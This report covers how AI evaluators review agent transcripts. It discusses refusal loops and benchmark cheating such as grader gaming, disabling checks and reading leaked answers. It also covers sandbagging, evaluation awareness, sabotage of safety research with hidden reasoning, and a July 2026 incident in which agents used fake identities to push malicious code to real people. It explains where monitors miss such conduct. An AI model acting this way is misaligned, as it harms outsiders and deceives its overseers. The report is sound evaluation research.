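In one early review, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts of nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything odd, then wrote programs to check how common each oddity was.

The worst problem was one model's repeated refusals, which showed up in the length of its transcripts. About 30% of the transcripts from this model, which AISI calls B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this apology into the tool for submitting flags, so the scaffold marked it as a wrong answer and prompted the model to continue. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether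 B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

Leaving out refusals doesn't fully correct a score that they lowered. If a model succeeds in 28% of all runs but refuses in 30% of them, it succeeds in 40% of the runs it attempted. That 40% is too high if the model refused mostly the hardest tasks, and too low if it refused mostly easy ones that looked dangerous. The tester needs new runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or with different instructions.

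Three other models gave up after an initial attempt. They declared the task impossible, asked for help from a user who wasn't there, or wrote instructions for somebody else to follow. Two of these models and one other used a tool in fewer than three-quarters of their messages, although they could do nothing to the target without one. AISI thought rewording the prompts might have helped. It also found that two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even with reasoning set to "high".

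Different checks on the same model can give different results. A keyword search found a standard refusal in 10% of the transcripts of a model called B5, and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. AISI also had another language model look for refusals in selected tasks, and that model found almost none from B5. The selected tasks may not have included the ones B5 refused. AISI recommends checking results by several methods and publishing the outcome with the score.

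### Right answers by the wrong route

CAISI built a similar tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* sorts the cheating it found into two kinds: solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which the agent passes the automatic scoring without doing what the task was meant to require.

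CAISI reports that on Cybench, a public set of puzzles from past hacking competitions, GPT-5 found the answer in online write-ups three times and OpenAI's older model o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents have to fix old bugs in open-source software, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was supposed to repair a fault that made a check in the program fail, but it disabled the check instead. CAISI caused one leak itself by leaving a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open.

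The highest rate of successful cheating was on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular known flaw in a server. Several models instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded these attacks as successes.

Cheating produced at least 4.8% of the results on CVE-Bench that counted as solutions or failures, against about 0.3% on each of the other two benchmarks. It was unevenly spread across models and tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks once. o4-mini passed five tasks (1%) by gaming the tests, while three other models never cheated successfully. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. The set has only 15 tasks, so one faulty task can noticeably change a model's score.

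Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess the flag, for example by combining words from the question, but none guessed correctly. Some agents on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests used to grade their work, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests first.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts as well as successes, so its rates aren't comparable with CAISI's. It covers hacking tests, in which agents are meant to break into systems, but only within a stated scope. Every model AISI analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI infers that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model.

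The models' methods also varied by developer. According to The Decoder's description of AISI's chart, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet, while Claude models tended to bypass the sandbox's restrictions. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from outside.

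### How a review works

A review usually starts with an automated scan, in which a language model reads each transcript and answers a set question, such as whether the agent broke a rule. AISI's cheating monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so a person can go straight to the suspicious step. In the earlier study of 6,390 transcripts, AISI got more reliable answers by scanning one message at a time than by scanning whole transcripts. Scanning 90 long, failed runs for one question cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 at that rate would have cost roughly £2,100.

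The tester then has to measure how many cases the monitor misses, using transcripts that people have already labelled. Suppose reviewers have 50 runs that they know contain cheating, and the monitor flags 40 of them. It catches 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. If it then finds 80 real cases in 1,000 new runs, the true number is probably about 100 and could plausibly be from 90 to 119.

Even the corrected number is probably too low. The labelled examples are ones that people noticed, and the monitor probably does worse on cheating that people would overlook. AISI tested its monitor against manually identified examples and still calls its published rates lower bounds. A monitor can also flag honest work. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the about 900 honest runs in the example, that would add 18 false cases to the 80 real ones. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce such errors,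 and CAISI had people confirm every successful case it reported.

People therefore need to read the flagged runs, and should also read some of the others. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs is the best protection against kinds of cheating that nobody thought to tell the monitor to look for. When the worry is an inflated score, reviewers should check successes more closely than failures, and surprising successes on hard tasks most closely of all. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

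AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, so asking them is not a reliable substitute for reviewing transcripts, though it would be much less work. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since models often described a prohibited action as allowed even when they admitted taking it. Clear rules in the task instructions, which Hamin and Edelman recommend, would at least remove that excuse and make the reviewer's decision easier.

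The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, isn't a reliable guide either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it couldn't make this check on them.

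Most of these checks happen after a run has ended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute has also monitored evaluations during runs since an incident in its own cyber tests.

### Rescoring the runs

Once reviewers have found the cheating, they must decide how to count it. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in two runs, fails without cheating in two, and cheats to reach the answer in six. Its success rate is 20% if the reviewers count cheating as failure and 80% if they count it as success. If they discard the six runs with cheating, the rate is 50%, based on only four runs.

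None of these three ways to handle cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure treats the agent as unable to do the task, when it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as success credits the agent with a skill it didn't show. Discarding the runs assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have done as well in them as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck.

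The choice hardly matters when few runs involve cheating, but it mattered a great deal when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, because METR detected more cheating than it had from any other public model in its simple scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

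| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. That difference amounts to about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR had found for models since 2023. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which were the most informative for such a capable model.

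METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals and that the model could not fully automate AI research. These conclusions may well be right, but they rested less on METR's own testing than readers of an outside evaluation would expect.

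The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, but testers often lack the time before a release. The first fix may also fail, since an agent that can't use one shortcut may look for another. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so a tester who changes the wording should also rerun older models before comparing them with the new one.

### Looking for sandbagging

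Cheating leaves evidence in the transcript, such as a visit to a website with the answers, but sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, may look exactly like a genuine mistake. Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that hid such an ability could be released to the public without the safeguards it needs.

The UK AI Security Institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and reported the result in December 2025. It found no case in which a model reasoned in its chain of thought about underperforming on purpose. In a few runs, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently.

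A null result like this can limit how common the behaviour is. If something never happens in a large number of independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. For 2,700 transcripts, the limit is 0.11%, or one run in 900. But this limit applies only to sandbagging that the monitor would have caught. If the monitor would catch one case in ten, the limit for all sandbagging rises to 1.1%. If it would catch none, because the models never write down an intention to sandbag, the scan sets no limit.

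The average could also hide a model that underperforms only on the most dangerous tasks. If those tasks accounted for 100 of the 2,700 transcripts, the limit for them would be 3%, even with a perfect monitor. Repeated runs by one model on one task aren't independent, which raises all these limits further.

The institute told models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to learn what its monitors could catch. Some models could do this subtly, including open-weight models several generations behind the best. The institute then compared monitors that read a model's text with probes, which are classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every difficulty level, while the text monitors got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model that was using tools, both became less accurate. Harder tasks cause more honest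 mistakes, and the monitors had trouble telling these from deliberate ones.

Sandbagging on instruction is also an imperfect substitute for spontaneous sandbagging. The institute found sandbagging harder to detect when it had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when it had told the model to underperform. Nobody knows which of these, if either, spontaneous sandbagging would resemble. The same month, UK AISI published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

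The scan covered models from 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. METR gives another reason to be cautious about a clean scan. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection.

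### When the model suspects a test

Sandbagging requires a model to recognise, or at least guess, that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness can distort other results too. A model might behave better than usual because somebody appears to be watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation appears to have real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts from a pool of 746, of which 413 came from tests, and asked questions such as whether the conversation looked like part of a benchmark. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At each of the three American developers in the study, newer models did better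 than older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

These results show what models can do when asked directly, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what they would notice by themselves. AISI also looks at what models bring up unprompted. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on tests it ran before models' release. According to a Chinese news report on that post, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation. These runs tested alignment, meaning whether a model follows its intended goals.

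A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and the 96% would be easier to interpret beside a figure for ordinary use. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models classed real coding conversations as tests about half the time. A model that always suspects a test can't behave well only during tests, so the worrying case is a model whose suspicions are usually correct and change its behaviour.

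Evidence about that change is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an October 2026 paper, cites work in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look good would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, improving its behaviour when the stated purpose was correct and worsening it when the purpose was wrong.

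*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much stronger reaction in a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears to, because the added line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

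Developers don't always publish this kind of comparison. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator had declined to give any assessment of another model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

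Declining to report a result is defensible when the evaluator cannot tell how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test. But if models come to recognise tests in nearly every run, evaluators who do the same will have nothing to report. Li and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of this awareness beside each safety result, and AISI already tests for it in its alignment work (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A tester can learn more by running the same task with and without the cues that reveal it is a test and comparing what the model does.

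A model that passes a test of ability has shown that it has the ability, even if it knew it was being tested. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence if the model suspected a test, but bad behaviour keeps most of its value as evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated, partly because the models they studied often gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

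## Testing for unsanctioned actions and keeping tests contained

A capability test measures whether an agent can do something when told to, while a propensity test measures how often it oversteps when given an ordinary job and an opportunity to do so. For example, a tester can measure an agent's skill at planting malicious code by telling it to plant some. To test its propensity, she asks it only to solve a puzzle and checks whether it plants the code anyway. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls testing whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do.

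### An opportunity instead of an instruction

One difficulty in testing for unsanctioned actions is that the result depends on the scenario. Someone testing a capability can try several prompts and budgets and report the best result, since a determined attacker would do the same. There is no equivalent best result for a tendency, because the tester wants to know what the agent usually does, and that depends on the situations it usually meets.

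Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 20% of runs when it can't finish the task within them, and in 1% of runs when it can. It will break them in 10.5% of all runs if half the tasks in a test are impossible within the rules, but in only 2.9% if a tenth are. Nobody knows how often agents meet such tasks in ordinary use, so neither figure predicts how this agent will behave there. These rates are more useful for comparing two models on the same scenarios, or one model before and after a single change. In April 2026 UK AISI published methods for studying when and why models act against their users' intentions.

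The wording of the instructions can also spoil a propensity test. If testers hint that they want the forbidden action, they measure the agent's obedience rather than its propensity to act without permission. Unclear rules are also a problem, because testers can't tell whether an agent that broke them was reckless or misunderstood its task.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making later models safe. A model that secretly did this work badly could make its successors less safe, and people might not notice. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, reports tests of four Claude models doing this kind of work: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

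In each of the test's 297 scenarios, the model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete a whole task without help. In some scenarios, the research would threaten the model's own continued operation, which gave it a possible motive for sabotage. Language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them. AISI found no case in which a model began to sabotage research by itself. The automated graders had flagged a few cases, but the reviewers judged these to be grading errors.

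Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also hardly ever refused the work, whereas earlier models often had. This makes the absence of sabotage more informative, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. But even if each scenario were an independent trial, zero cases in 297 would be compatible with a true sabotage rate of about 1%. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a month would have about 100 sabotaged.

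AISI also ran a continuation test. A separate model wrote records of an agent starting to sabotage a task. AISI cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as the history of its task. The tested model could then report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Started sabotage unprompted | Actively continued sabotage | Hid it when continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
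| Claude Mythos Preview | No cases found | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No cases found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No cases found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No cases found | 0% | – |

In 65% of the cases where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview then continued it, the model's private reasoning discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as harmless. The 65% is not a share of all test cases. AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the other models.

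The continuation test is less direct evidence than the unprompted one, because a model may never be given a task that someone else has already begun to sabotage. This could happen when several models share a project and one takes over another's work. It's also unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

Opus 4.7 had the best record, but AISI found that it mentioned unusually often, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Its good behaviour may therefore reflect caution about being watched. When AISI asked directly, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. In AISI's November 2025 tests, models did little better than chance at a similar task. The scenarios had changed in between, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tests may not stay realistic for long.

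### The July 2026 incident

The April scenarios concerned research inside AI companies. Three months later, a newer Claude model took much more serious unsanctioned actions in a test AISI had designed to measure hacking ability.

AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It told the agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. It gave them access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice in tests of frontier models.

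Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It proposed malicious code for a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

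Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. One agent posted public offers to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used this material.

According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside internet services, and connected a server containing attack code to the public internet. That setup didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone else's system contacted the server.

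AISI's security team noticed the incident on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the discovery, but the activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had acted against outsiders for up to three days before anyone noticed.

AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that the agents sometimes came close to succeeding, and that the obstacle was a person's caution rather than a technical barrier. It also stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox or attacked AISI's systems. The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them.

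### What the counts support

The 8% figure (10 of 122 runs) combines models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
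| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each had kept its own rate, the overall rate would have been 3.4%. The clean records of the other five models are weak evidence that their true rates are low, because they averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 30%.

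Mythos 5 seems to have behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two had the same tendency, a split this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. But this calculation and the intervals in the table assume independent runs, and some agents used what others had left behind, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's only case involved another agent's access token, presumably from a Mythos 5 agent, and without that token the run might have had no unsanctioned actions.

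Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give a misleading rate, because the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and most came from one agent's sustained effort. The count also depends on how the investigators separated one action from the next. For example, creating three fake accounts could count as one action or three.

### Why the agents did it

AISI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to solve the range. Nobody told them to deceive people, but they kept looking for ways to complete a hard task, and some of the ways they found involved deception. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the rules allowed no solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

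According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but it didn't explain what the agents could and couldn't do on the open internet. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that a model with alignment training would need that instruction.

That gap makes it harder to call all 19 actions disobedience. An agent that used an outside service to test a connection might have misread the rules. Inventing several people to get malicious code past a reviewer is much harder to excuse, unless the agent thought the reviewer was part of the simulation.

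In August AISI couldn't say whether the agent had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's careful description of activity "directed at what were, in practice, real people and organisations". Clearer signs of what is real should prevent a repeat if the agent was mistaken, but not if it would have acted the same way knowing the targets were real.

To investigate, Järviniemi and colleagues built simulated copies of the original test, watched what Mythos 5 did in them and questioned it about the limits of its task. As in July, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a sincere mistake doesn't explain all of the behaviour. They found similar results in models from other developers, though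 Mythos 5's were the most pronounced. AISI (2026) published these findings on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's own analysis.

Separate incidents that Anthropic assessed in September provide stronger evidence. In four hacking tests built by an outside partner, Claude models broke into real systems. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.

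Anthropic edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw at chosen points in that transcript and reran the model from there. If a belief that the world was simulated had been driving the attack, evidence against that belief should have made the model less likely to continue. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model single results from the run without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

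In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own accounts. Instead, it blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Different models needed different remedies. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that it didn't have permission, the model attacked much less often.

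### Repeating the situation in a simulation

An incident proves that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor measure of how common the behaviour is, because nobody controlled the conditions and nobody can ethically repeat it with more strangers. In a simulation, testers can run the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail, and compare models that weren't involved in the incident.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it for unsanctioned actions using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment. When the agent types a command or writes to a software developer, another model produces the reply, so nothing reaches the outside world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI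 had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are partly meant to block such attacks.

Published accounts differ on how often GPT-6 Astra attacked. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rate in its title, while other press accounts give 60 of 499 simulations, or 12%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. No whole number of runs out of 499 rounds to 29.2%, so the two figures probably cover different sets of runs. The accounts may also define an attack differently. AISI's ranking of the three models is safer to quote than either rate.

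OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra was released, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both results can be correct, because they come from different situations. OpenAI's coding tasks are probably a better guide to how the model behaves in everyday programming, and AISI's scenarios are probably a better guide to how it behaves when given a hard hacking challenge. Flags can also fall because less evidence is visible to monitors. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, though the company also bases its claim of better alignment on other tests. OpenAI's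 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised six days after publication) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Anthropic replicated its own incidents with a hacking puzzle that had no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of runs. But Anthropic built its puzzle to provoke the behaviour, so its rates can't be compared with AISI's, let alone with those in ordinary use.

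Models can also recognise that they are in a simulation, and this weakness is hard to remove. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their behaviour may not show what they would do to real people. Even if they would act this way only when they believe they are in a simulation, that is less reassuring given Järviniemi and colleagues' finding that Mythos 5 reaches the same conclusion on invalid grounds. A model that is too ready to call the world a simulation will sometimes be wrong, and could then harm real people.

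A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation kept out of training. This supports a real improvement in one tendency, but doesn't rule out that awareness also lowered the newer models' attack rates.

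### Containing the next test

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra could still go ahead because its agents could not reach real systems. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most evaluations. It had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to tighten control of internet access, monitor runs, and reassess how it designs tests and their environments.

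AISI no longer gives agents in its cyber tests open internet access by default, and staff have to justify any access they grant. All its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. Such controls can, for example, let an agent download software from approved sites but not post messages or open accounts. They would have prevented most of what happened in July while still giving agents the tools they were connected to the internet to get.

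These restrictions make the tests less realistic. A human attacker can look up an obscure flaw or download a tool that the testers didn't provide, and an agent that can't may score lower than it would outside the test. Testers can partly correct for this by recording blocked requests and checking whether any would have helped. They should also rerun an older model under the new rules before comparing scores from before and after the change. The restrictions may not matter much for the strongest models, since GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy came after the restart.

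Containment is a greater drawback for propensity tests. An agent in a sealed network can't attack strangers, so its good behaviour there is no evidence of restraint. Institutes therefore have to study restraint mostly in simulations, which the model may recognise as simulations. This limitation seems acceptable, because the alternative is to experiment on people who haven't consented.

Monitoring during a run would have shortened the three days before discovery, but monitors can fail. When Anthropic tested several kinds on its own incidents, its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident because they also treated Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated as true. A monitor should therefore check what an agent does and where its traffic goes, whatever reasons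 the agent gives. AISI's own alarm in July came from network traffic.

AISI has also added checks that every task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Impossible tasks distort capability scores and seem to make agents more likely to break rules. Anthropic now deliberately includes one in its pre-release tests. It had never before tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. An unsolvable task can be a good test of an agent's propensity to break rules if the tester knows it is unsolvable and has contained it.

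Testers can also give a model internet access by accident. Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The name of the fictional company they had to attack happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Testers can guard against this by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test. They can also give fictional targets addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that no real site can use it, though a model may well recognise the ending.

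No agent tried to break through the sandbox walls in the July incident, so better walls would not have prevented it. They still matter because a capable agent could use details about its testers to recognise a test or deceive the staff. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of its research history. Australia's government cyber security site has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

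AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected", as it wrote in October. Even so, the Zero Energy range, which AISI used after the new checks were in place, had a configuration error that gave agents a head start. The error harmed no outsiders because the range was a simulation.

Developers have responded by setting conditions for their testers. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and reasons to stop a test. These are reasonable precautions for a company sharing a dangerous model, but they also give developers more say over how an institute tests their models. An institute that depends on voluntary access has little power to object to a condition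 that would weaken its results.

An outside review could help settle which precautions are necessary. In August AISI announced that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. It initially runs for eight weeks and doesn't cover the AISI incident.

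## Comparing models across developers and countries

A developer can set conditions for testing a closed model, but not for testing a model whose weights it has published. Most of CAISI's published model assessments cover open-weight models from China. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the institute to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The institute must also assess the state of international competition in AI. Its reports therefore compare each Chinese model with older American ones, and usually name the American model it most resembles. The Chinese model's lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

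### The tests behind the comparison

CAISI tests models as agents in two fields, hacking and software engineering. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from 41 known flaws | 21% | – | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39% | 32% | 71% | 66% |
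| PortBench | Rewrite a command-line program in another programming language | 42% | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix 489 real problems in open-source software | 75% | 74% | 81% | 90% |

In ExploitBench, the agent gets a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI checks for 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker wants, and reports the share the agent reached.

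All the models work in a simple scaffold, and CAISI limits most runs by weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. Repeats add up because an agent rereads its history at each step. An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 200,000 were new, would use 546,000 weighted tokens. The limit is 1 million on PortBench and the capture-the-flag challenges, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. These limits can't be compared directly with limits on unweighted tokens.

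For these capability tests, CAISI turns off the external filters around American models but leaves the models' learned refusals in place. It runs the Chinese models on its own servers and checks the setup by reproducing some of the developer's published scores.

CAISI's overall capability score also includes tests that involve no agent. In the May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, three of the five domains were science questions, mathematics problems and abstract puzzles, which together carried 60% of the weight. A model can therefore raise its overall score without becoming better at working alone.

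### From test results to months

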